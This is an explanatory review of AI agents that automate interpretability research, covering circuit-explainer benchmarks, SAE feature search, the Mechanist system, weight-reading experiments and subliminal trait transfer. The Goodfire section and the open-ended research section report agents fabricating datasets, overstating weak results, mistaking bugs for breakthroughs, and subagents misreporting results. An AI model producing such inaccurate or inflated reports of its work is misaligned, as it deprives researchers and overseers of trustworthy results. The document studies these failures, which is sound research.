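The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what the blocks of neurons compute instead of rebuilding their activations. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The researchers replace the model's neurons with the transcoder. For a single prompt, they then hold the attention patterns fixed and add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the original output. With attention fixed, features affect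 each other linearly, so one feature's effect on a second is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2 to the second feature's input. A program computes these contributions, removes the minor ones and draws the rest as a graph.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contains features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model worked out the state before answering, because the graph predicted the new answer.

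Software draws the graph, but people still have to interpret it. They read the text that activates each feature, label the feature, group similar features together, and choose interventions to test the explanation. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic estimated that this takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, and its researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each explained prompt takes about 12 hours, so one person would need six working years to explain a thousand. The graphs also don't show why the attention heads attended where they did, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

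### An agent that explains circuits

A June 2026 study, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tests whether AI agents could take over the work of explaining circuits that researchers have already located. Its agent is called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain).

The researchers needed circuits with known explanations, so they used 84 small transformers with planted mechanisms. Each began as a short program for a task such as counting, sorting or matching. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training gave it more natural weights while keeping the same circuit. The circuits contain 163 components in total, with an average of about two per circuit and a maximum of ten. The researchers used the original programs to describe each component and give it one of five tags, such as "indicator" for a part that detects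 a property or "router" for one that moves content between positions. They left out the task of identifying indirect objects because a language model might remember the published answer.

HYVE receives a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's components. It takes the components one at a time:

1. It plans an observation, writes the code, runs it and summarises the result.
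2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention that could prove the hypothesis wrong, runs it and decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.
4. If the evidence doesn't, it returns to step 2 with the failed hypothesis in view.

HYVE gets up to three rounds per component and five attempts at running code in each stage. If no hypothesis has passed by then, it keeps its last one as a tentative answer. It receives the five tags only at the end, so that they don't limit its hypotheses.

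One of the 84 models reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c", "x", "a", it answers 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the output of the first layer's neurons on "x" differed from their output on other letters by about 2.65, while their outputs on the other letters differed from each other by less than 0.1. It proposed, correctly, that these neurons detect "x". To test this, it replaced the output on "x" with the output on a different letter, which had 97% of the effect it expected. The reverse swap had 99%.

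An agent's account of the same model's other component, an attention head, was only half right. The head attends equally to all positions so far and averages the yes-or-no signals from the first layer. The agent claimed that it attends mostly to the positions with an "x" and turns them into a fraction. The validation plan was to remove the head and see whether the fractions got worse, but they would get worse under either account, so the test could not show which was right.

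Two language models graded the explanations, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, these grades agreed well with those of human judges.

| Model running HYVE | Correct tags | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
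| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the tag "mapper" and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The task scores are also weak evidence of how well an agent understood the circuits, because the agent sees examples of the task. The researchers gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the same models without HYVE's fixed steps, and it described the whole task correctly as often as HYVE did. But it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. The description scores are the fairest measure of whether the agents understood the parts, and the highest was 0.59.

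The agents were weaker at testing hypotheses than at forming them. In a sample of 17 components, 94% of the hypotheses from each of the three stronger models followed fully from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because it mixed up array dimensions or miscounted positions by one. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were less well targeted.

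Human judges also found the tests hard to grade. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.37 to 0.46 on whether a plan really tested the hypothesis, but 0.96 on whether the agent had described the whole task correctly. Better agents may fix the coding errors fairly soon, but people would still disagree about what counts as a good test.

Skipping the validation stage lowered the description score from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini and from 0.46 to 0.45 with GPT-5.4, so most of the score came from the first guess. This may be partly because the circuits are tiny and perform simple, familiar tasks. In a larger model, the first guess would probably be wrong more often.

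The whole benchmark cost $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini, or 91 and 21 cents per component. That is hundreds of times the price of an automatic feature label, but far less than paying a researcher for hours of work.

### The mental arithmetic circuit

In 2025 Mamidanna and colleagues found a small subgraph that lets Llama-3-8B answer prompts such as "A+B+C=" in one step. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* also tests HYVE on ten components of this circuit, which comes from a normally trained model. The researchers worked out each component's role by running interventions on 99 sums that the model gets right.

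Three attention heads carry the numbers A, B and C, one each, to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Removing only the head for A lowers accuracy from 100% to 19%, and removing only the head for B lowers it to 37%. Removing only the head for C lowers it to 75%, because two backup heads also carry C. Removing the first backup alone lowers accuracy by 2 points, but removing it after the main head for C lowers accuracy from 75% to 41%. Removing the second backup as well lowers it to 12%.

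The researchers deliberately included four components that look important but aren't. One is the block of neurons in the last layer. Its output strongly favours the right answer when read directly as a prediction, but removing the block lowers accuracy by only 1 point.

Three people graded the agents' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of ten right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the planted circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that good scores on planted circuits may not carry over to real ones.

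The loop did help in one case. HYVE first proposed that the second backup head was a main carrier of C, but removing the head caused no drop in accuracy. HYVE then proposed instead that the head was a backup, removed it together with the other two, and found a further large drop. An agent that stopped after the first test might have concluded that the head does nothing.

### When a faithful circuit is the wrong account

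A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on every test prompt and still be a wrong account of how the model works. Suppose someone tests a Greater-Than circuit only on wars that began in the first half of a century. A circuit that compares the two years would pass, and so would one that ignores the start year and always favours end years in the second half. The two circuits would differ on a war that began in 1570, but the test includes no such war.

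The choice of altered prompt also narrows the claim. For indirect objects, Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name. A circuit for that choice need not explain how the model produces the right name. A faithful circuit can also be incomplete, as the arithmetic heads show. A circuit with only the three main heads might reproduce most answers, which could lead someone to expect the model to lose track of C if the main head for C were disabled, but the model would still get most sums right.

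Some search methods can also find circuits that don't exist. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two other methods on trained networks and on reset networks, which can't do the task. All three methods reproduced the behaviour of the trained networks better than that of the reset ones, which suggests that they detect something real. But the two other methods could also partly fit the reset networks, which makes them more likely to return false circuits.

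Researchers can test circuit-finding methods on a model in which they have planted a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model to identify indirect objects and measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The versions of attribution patching that rank single edges scored between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random edges, so they do find real circuits. The versions that rank whole nodes scored 0.30 and 0.62. But the edge-level versions rank differently on faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit behaves like the full model. The version that replaces activations with their averages scored 0.78 on the planted circuit, and the plain version, which uses altered prompts, scored 0.73. On GPT-2 Small, though, the averaging version's circuits were much less faithful, at 0.29 against 0.03, where zero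 is best. The version with the best average faithfulness scored only 0.71 on the planted circuit. The order could change with another planted model, but these results are direct evidence that the more faithful method doesn't always find more of the true circuit.

The other reply is to require an explanation to do more than match the model's normal answers. A second track of the benchmark does this for claims about what a model's activations represent. For example, the claim might be that a certain direction in the activations determines whether the model carries a 1 when it adds. If that is right, copying the value along that direction from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25, which does, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. A wrong explanation is unlikely to predict that mistake. When Mueller and colleagues tried several methods, they got the predicted answer at most 65%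 of the time in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 2, even at the best layer. Either these models don't always add by carrying, or the methods didn't fully locate the carry.

Searching harder for the right direction is risky too. In the 2025 competition, one team used more flexible, nonlinear methods and raised the scores for facts about cities, such as their country, by about 10 points. Arad and colleagues caution that methods this flexible can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. It would help to run the same search on a network with random weights, a control like the one Heap and colleagues proposed for feature labels. If the search finds a carry there too, finding one in Llama is no evidence that Llama uses it.

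## Agents that search for features and run whole studies

HYVE starts with a list of the parts it has to explain. Other agents have to find the parts themselves, and some start with only a topic and run a whole study of it.

The first well-known agent to run its own interpretability experiments was MAIA, which a team at MIT presented in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). It labels neurons in image models. A model that handles both text and images writes short programs that find the images that activate a neuron most, generate or edit images, and measure the neuron's activation on the results. To test whether a neuron detects wheels, for example, MAIA can remove the wheels from a picture of a car and measure how the activation changes. The team found MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of human experts, and also tested it on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions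 were known. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that MAIA running on GPT-4o gave no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in another, and that the open models it tried couldn't write code that ran. The version in *AnyBottle* (2026) has a shorter prompt for models that run locally, and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

### A search through 131,072 features

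MAIA is given a neuron to describe, whereas an agent doing feature search is given a concept and has to find the part of the network that represents it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents, for instance, write sets of prompts, link the prompts that produce similar activations, and look for features that separate the sets. *SAEScientist-Bench* measures how well agents do this kind of search.

Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including cats, Portuguese, weather forecasts and clinical symptoms. Three concepts appear twice, at different layers of the subject model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. A public SAE at each layer has 131,072 features, and the agent has to submit the one that best represents the concept. The agent can send up to 64 texts at a time to a tool, which returns either the features the texts activate most or the activations of candidate features the agent names. The agent can make as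 many requests as it wants within an hour.

The evaluators hold out eight texts that express the concept and twelve controls that don't. Eight of the controls are easy to confuse with the concept, such as an English text about Portuguese. Each concept also has an "expert" feature that people chose in advance. The evaluators compute three scores.

**Rank** measures how prominent the feature is when the concept is present. For each of the eight positive texts, the evaluators order all the features by activation (the average of a feature's three highest tokens) and note the position of the submitted one. If $r_f$ is its average position and $r_{\text{exp}}$ that of the expert feature, the score is

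$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\, r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the expert feature has an average position of 2 and the agent's has 6, the score is 200 × 2/(2 + 6) = 50. A feature that equals the expert's scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200. A feature that is inactive on a text is ranked last, at 131,072, so one inactive text can severely lower the score. Against the same expert feature, a feature that came second on seven texts and was inactive on the eighth would score about 0.02.

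**Activation** measures whether the feature separates the concept from the controls:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

Here the AUROC is the chance that a random positive text activates the feature more than a random control does. Eight positive texts and twelve controls make 96 pairs. If the positive text activates the feature more in 93 of them, the AUROC is 0.969 and the score is about 94.

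**Steering** measures whether the feature changes what the model writes. The evaluators steer the model with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary requests, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept shows in each answer. It also rates answers from the unmodified model and from a model pushed in a random direction of the same length. If $t$ is the average rating with the feature and $c$ is the higher of the two comparison averages, the score is

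$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\; t - c)$$

With average ratings of 2.4 for the feature, 0.2 for the unmodified model and 0.4 for the random direction, the score is 25 × (2.4 − 0.4) = 50.

The overall score is the average of the three. Ten agent set-ups did every task three times. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
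| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The order at the top means little, because the three best agents are within a point of each other and scores varied by about two points between runs. The difference between columns is more informative, since agents came much closer to the expert score on Activation than on Steering. On Activation, the best agent's features put about three and a half of the 96 pairs in the wrong order, and the expert features about half a pair. On Steering, the best agent reached only a little over half the expert score. The agents' overall ranking closely followed their ranking on a general intelligence index (correlation 0.8), so this skill may well improve as models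 do.

### Misread measurements

According to the logs, the better agents usually found the expert feature among the 131,072 available but often did not submit it. Claude Opus 5 had it among its candidates in 57 of its 60 runs but submitted it in only 25. In 27 runs it tested the feature and preferred another, and in five it never tested the feature. Claude Sonnet 5 found the expert feature in 54 runs, submitted it in 24, and passed over it without testing it in 21.

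Some of these choices were plain errors in reading the results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 wrote a sensible test using a Portuguese sentence and its Spanish and English translations, but then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). On the held-back texts, the feature got a Steering score of 0 and a Rank score of 0.08, the score it would get if it were inactive on two of the eight Portuguese texts. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when searching for a clinical symptoms feature. Its candidate had an activation of 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, which the agent dismissed as negligible in its report. The feature seems to respond to the format of clinical documents. When the evaluators steered Gemma with it, Gemma answered a request for a short self-introduction with a rambling medical history.

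Opus 5 also gave the best example of the skill missing in those cases. While looking for a feature that represents a cat, it found one that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tested that feature on "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it and chose the expert feature, which activated at 1.27 and 0 on the same two phrases.

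More searching does not fix this kind of error. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 test texts per run and came first, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and came sixth. In the Portuguese case, the agent's results already included the number that should have ruled out the feature. A fixed rule that rejects any candidate more active on a translation than on the original would have caught the error, but somebody has to think of such a rule for each new kind of question.

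### How good the expert features are

The researchers took some expert features, such as the one for cats, from presets on Neuronpedia. For the others, they used a set of test texts to retrieve candidates, then confirmed them on the same texts they later used to grade the agents. The agents never saw those texts. The expert score of 98.92 on Activation therefore partly reflects how the features were selected, and the true gap on that measure may be smaller than six points.

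When searching for a Portuguese feature, GPT-5.6 Sol tested the expert feature on two Portuguese passages, where its activation was 20.96 and 26.81, and on an English description of the language, where it was 33.67. This gave Sol reason to think the feature was not specific to Portuguese text. It instead submitted a feature whose activations on the same three texts were 7.04, 6.62 and 0. That feature scored 100 on Activation and 88.75 on Steering, where the expert feature scored 85. But its average position in the dictionary was 643, against 13 for the expert feature, so its Rank score was 3.97 and its overall score was 64 against 95. Whether Sol chose badly depends on whether a user wants the cleanest feature or the most prominent one. Opus 5's choice may have been equally defensible in some of the 27 runs where it tested and rejected the expert feature.

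The expert features don't always have the highest Steering scores either. For real estate listings, the expert feature scored 39, while two features that agents preferred scored 90 and 94. None of nine runs by three models chose the expert feature. But the two preferred features made 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers incoherent or badly repetitive. The Steering score doesn't measure this, so a feature can score high by pushing the concept into the text even if it ruins the text.

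The steering comparison has other weak points. The evaluators used five trial prompts to tune the steering strength for each feature an agent chose, and lowered it if the answers broke down. Each expert feature kept a strength that the researchers had fixed earlier. Part of the gap between 31.47 and 57.75 could come from this difference. GPT-4o, the only judge, rated every answer twice with the source model hidden, but a second rating by the same model tends to repeat any systematic error. The researchers list human checking as future work. Better grading probably wouldn't close the gap, but this benchmark isn't enough to establish its true size.

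The agents also knew which concept to look for, because the task named it. In a real study, such as an audit of a model for hidden behaviour, an agent has to work that out too.

### How Mechanist runs a study

The system in *Mechanist* goes much further, turning a topic supplied by a person into a finished set of results. Its four agents, which all ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the published case studies, work in sequence and pass files to each other instead of sharing one long conversation.

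1. The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 interpretability papers and blog posts, and a larger one of 43 million papers from 26 fields, then proposes hypotheses.
2. The experiment agent chooses data, models, methods and measures, runs a quick sanity check, and then the full experiment.
3. The verification agent checks that each reported number comes from an experiment that actually finished. If the evidence supports a conclusion, it tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model.
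4. If something fails, the iteration agent sends the work back to the first or second stage, using a separate review by GPT-5.4. The loop ends when the conclusions hold up or the budget for revisions runs out.

The second stage uses the library of 32 methods, which are grouped into eleven families, including activation patching, SAEs and circuit discovery. Each method comes with working code, instructions, and a list of common failures with suggested fixes. These entries record some of what an experienced researcher knows. For example, the entry for probes includes a warning that a probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use, so an intervention should follow.

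The library seems to help. The researchers gave Mechanist, Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist the main claims of 16 recent papers to test, without the papers themselves. Three human experts graded the attempts on four criteria, from data handling to analysis. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on these, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. When one claim called for a particular steering technique, Claude Code used a more common one instead and didn't tune the steering strength. These grades are good evidence that Mechanist can carry out an interpretability experiment properly. They are weaker evidence that it can make discoveries, since each system was testing a claim that somebody else had already published.

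### Mechanist's four case studies

**Traits that pass through clean data.** In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Mechanist tested whether a trait could pass through data that show the opposite behavior. It trained a teacher to give unsafe laboratory advice, collected the teacher's answers to safety questions, used GPT-4o to discard the unsafe ones, and trained a student on 2,380 of the rest. On 133 multiple-choice questions with pictures, the student chose an unsafe answer 48.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the untrained student and 18.3% for one that learned from a normal teacher.

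A simpler explanation is that the filter let poor advice through. One answer that passed tells people to store used sharps in containers until a healthcare provider has confirmed the collection instructions, which is vague at best. A student could learn bad habits from thousands of answers like this without any hidden signal. In the standard experiments, teacher and student start from the same base model, so training a student from a different one would be a good test. If it became just as unsafe, the content of the answers would be the likelier cause. It is unclear whether the teacher and student shared a base model here, because the write-up's main text lists the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B, the same as the student, but its appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

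A second experiment, with images, is harder to explain by filtering mistakes, because a filter can recognise a banana much more easily than bad safety advice. A teacher model that preferred bananas drew fruit, and a filter removed every image of a banana. A student model trained on the remaining 164 images drew a banana as its favourite fruit 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the control.

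The second study looks at which attention heads a model uses when a prompt describes someone's false belief. For example, the 2026 World Cup final took place in New Jersey. If the prompt states that James believes it was in Los Angeles, the model should answer "New Jersey" when asked about reality and "Los Angeles" when asked what James thinks. In Pythia-1B, removing one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on belief questions from 86% to 34%. Removing three other heads cut accuracy on reality questions from 78% to 21%. Removing random heads changed little, and the model's general ability to predict text stayed nearly the same. Mechanist also checked copies of the model saved during training and found that each set of heads became important as the matching ability developed.

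This careful causal work shows that the heads matter for these prompts, but it is less clear whether they have anything to do with beliefs. When Mechanist removed the three heads, accuracy on James's beliefs rose to 100%. The model was choosing between two answers, so its 21% accuracy on the questions about reality means it gave James's answer 79% of the time. A model that just repeated the place named in the prompt would behave much like this. The three heads may therefore help the model resist copying, whatever the source of the false statement. Replacing James with an old poster that gives the wrong city would test this. If the same heads mattered, "belief" would be too narrow a label, a problem that automatic feature labels also have. The pattern is also less tidy in other models, such as Pythia-2.8B, where it took 25 heads to account for the questions about reality.

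**Using the heads to improve answers.** Mechanist then trained a small classifier to recognise which kind of question a prompt asks, and amplified the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points, but this is a weak comparison because the Pythia models aren't trained to follow instructions. The largest gain came in Pythia-410M, where the appendix reports "no clean localization" of the heads. If amplifying heads works best where the mechanism is least clear, the accuracy gains can't be strong evidence for the theory of the mechanism.

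A user asked Mechanist to make Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, produce sequences whose proteins contain more alpha helices, a common spiral structure. Mechanist searched the existing descriptions of an SAE's features, found one for alpha helices, and activated that feature during generation. Across 900 sequences, the average helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while activating a random feature gave 43.2%. Mechanist also found the steering strength beyond which the sequences began to break down. ESMFold, another AI model, predicted the helix content, and nobody made the proteins. The result still supports the modest claim that the existing feature label was accurate enough to use.

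The human experts graded the 16 reproductions. For the four case studies, the researchers report only checks by Mechanist's own agents and the GPT-5.4 reviewer. People chose the topics and the criteria for success and could step in at any stage, but the researchers do not say how often they did. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank a colleague for investigating DNA generation with Evo 2, so a person probably did some of the groundwork for the last study. They recommend using Mechanist together with people to safeguard the reliability of its findings.

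### Over-optimistic agents at Goodfire

Goodfire, whose researchers use agents every day, has written more frankly about what goes wrong. Its agent, Scribe, has had some striking successes. In an early test, the researchers gave it Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It picked out one that responds to ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in their Evo 2 paper, so the researchers could recognise the success immediately.

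Goodfire has found that research agents tend to be too optimistic about their results. An agent that can't download a dataset may invent one and plot the trend it expects. It may describe an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or build its report around the one input in a hundred that worked. It may also mistake a bug for a breakthrough and report 100% accuracy without questioning it. Research has no equivalent of the test suite that a software agent can run to check its code, and Goodfire thinks models lack the experience needed to recognise when a result is too good to be true.

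Its main remedy is a second agent that criticises the first, either during or after the work. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's experiment code. Running several agents on the same question also helps, since one may find something the others miss, and agreement between them is a kind of replication, though a weaker one if they all run on the same model.

Human checking remains the main limit on how many experiments Goodfire can use. Goodfire argues that a backlog of unread experiments does less harm than a backlog of unread code, because an unread experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on something else, while code that nobody understands hinders everyone's work. That holds as long as nobody builds on the unread results. Mechanist stores established findings for later rounds of research, so an error its verification agent missed could shape new hypotheses.

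These are examples from one company, with models from 2025, and Goodfire expects many of the problems to disappear as models improve.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a harder standard. It took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent got one question, six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power and access to the web, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded it.

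Both papers involve what goes on inside models, though neither is strictly an interpretability study. One is about how language models represent personas and how well people can control them. The other is about building a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, is given data unlike its training data. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents' research scored poorly. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got 2 and the TabPFN paper got 1.

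Both agents started with good ideas, close to the authors' first approaches, but gave up on them too early. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches on data with artificial changes, dropped them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining 110 hours or so writing a paper to argue that no such detector was possible. Each agent used less than half of its model budget.

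AI reviewers read the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the points that the human authors later raised, such as hand-picked data, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. But one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. Goodfire's remedy, a second agent that criticises the first, therefore solved only part of the problem here, because the first agent also has to know which criticisms should make it start again.

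The agents were more honest than Goodfire's experience suggests. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its paper look better. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Better models or the instruction to check may explain the difference.

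Several things weaken the result. It rests on two questions and a handful of runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. Some of the team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also could not report failure without writing a paper. To check whether the set-up was at fault, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced weak experiments and no new contribution. Two questions can't show how often agents would fail at research, but a fault in the first set-up is an unlikely explanation, since a second model failed in the same ways.

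In the TabPFN paper, an agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this "a huge leap". This is the mistake that would matter most in interpretability. An agent searching a model for signs of deception could make it after a few failed probes, and a report that the model isn't deceptive would be much harder to check than a feature label.

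## Language models that read a network's weights directly

Mechanist and the other research agents learn about a network mainly by running it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT blog post published on 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab report that a language model can sometimes tell what a small network does from its weights alone. They printed the weights as rows of numbers, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and asked in plain English what the network had learned to do, how to fix it, or which weights a new network should have.

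A language model that could read a network's weights might find hidden behaviour that no test had triggered. But most of the MIT results come from one to four attempts, and the post includes no grading rules. Other researchers repeated and varied the experiments within two weeks, and their controls give a better idea of what the AI models had understood.

### The MIT experiments

Four of the eight experiments are about reading weights. In one, Astra named the games that four small networks had learned by trial and error to play on a 10 × 10 board (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway), without a list of candidates. In another, it named the shape that each of three image generators draws, though it sketched the shapes as outlines and the generators draw them filled in. A third experiment used the middle layers of three small language models, without the layers that connect them to characters.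 Astra named the training language (Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English) in all six attempts and listed exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text.

Astra was tested on three pairs of models based on Google's Gemma 3 270M. In each pair, extra training had made one model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. In four attempts from the weights alone, Astra never identified the sycophantic one. It got all three pairs right after the researchers let it see which earlier words each attention head attends to, on prompts that Astra wrote itself. With this tool, Astra was running the model, as other interpretability agents do.

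The task was to repair a network in two experiments and to produce a new one in two others. The table follows Kundu's summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026).

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra had besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | About 17,000 | Labels for the inputs | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape | 23,824 | Nothing | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 |
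| Find the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python and the tool | 3 of 3 pairs |
| Repair a car controller that stalls on a ramp | 171,664 | Nothing | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
| Repair a reasoning model stuck in loops | 0.8 billion | Python and 50 requests to run the model | Maths score from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,486 | Rules and source code | 517 points, against 25 after ordinary training |
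| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of equal size |

The ordinary training that scored 25 points was probably weak. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which a tuned version of the same method reached about 679 points, although the two set-ups may differ.

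### What the first layer gives away

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day sprint the day after the post appeared. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 runs. When the team shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they must have identified the game from the arrangement of the weights.

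Most of the information is in the first layer. The prompt tells Astra what each input stands for: a particular square, and whether it holds the player, a moving object, a target or an obstacle. In simple gradient descent, each training step changes the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, x_i\, \delta_j$$

where $x_i$ is the input's value, $\delta_j$ measures how the error changes with the neuron's sum, and $\eta$ is the step size. If a target never appears on some square, $x_i$ is always 0 for that input and the weight keeps its small starting value. After training, the large first-layer weights therefore mark the squares where each kind of object appeared. Breakout's paddle leaves a row along the bottom, Pong's leaves a column, and Pac-Man leaves the corridors of a maze. The blogger Sean Goedecke drew these maps with a few lines of code, and a person can recognise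 the games from them.

To find out whether Astra reads anything more, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT post. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a hole and hits a mole with the "do nothing" action. Astra named this game in all three runs and found its nine holes. An earlier network with less training used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it wrongly reported that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the hitting action.

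In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but it called the game Frogger each time and never identified that the ship fires the hazards. It went beyond the layout in one of three runs on a shooting game, where the player is stuck on the middle row and "up" and "down" fire shots. In that run, it inferred that those actions must do something other than move the player, because the player never leaves the row. Astra mostly missed what the network does with its inputs, which matters most to an auditor because it is harder to see than where the inputs are.

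A stricter test of understanding is to write a program that behaves exactly like the network. Claude and Astra each did this in Python for the Breakout network that Astra had written, under instructions not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions that the team tested. The two models agreed that two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Neither found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores.

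This network is much easier to read than a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of its neurons work as on-off switches. Ordinary training makes nearly all the weights nonzero, though mostly small. Goworek and colleagues suggest that such networks could serve as test cases for interpretability methods, because the AI that writes them also explains each neuron. But they found that Astra writes good networks only when a short program can do the task. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were about 50% accurate, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97% for ordinary training. People train networks largely for tasks that nobody can write a program for, so the networks they most need to understand will rarely look like this one.

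### Familiar answers

Kundu repeated the MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks, and set the grading rules before each experiment. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained. On networks that play Atari games, it named the correct game in 14 of 20 attempts: 5 of 5 for Pong and Freeway, 4 of 5 for Breakout and 0 of 5 for Ms. Pac-Man.

These networks read the 128 bytes of the console's memory, and Claude correctly found the bytes on which each network depends most. To name the game, it usually compared those bytes with published maps it remembered, which list what each byte stores. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no map that matched them. Its confidence was a useful guide here, averaging 0.71 on right answers and 0.23 on wrong ones.

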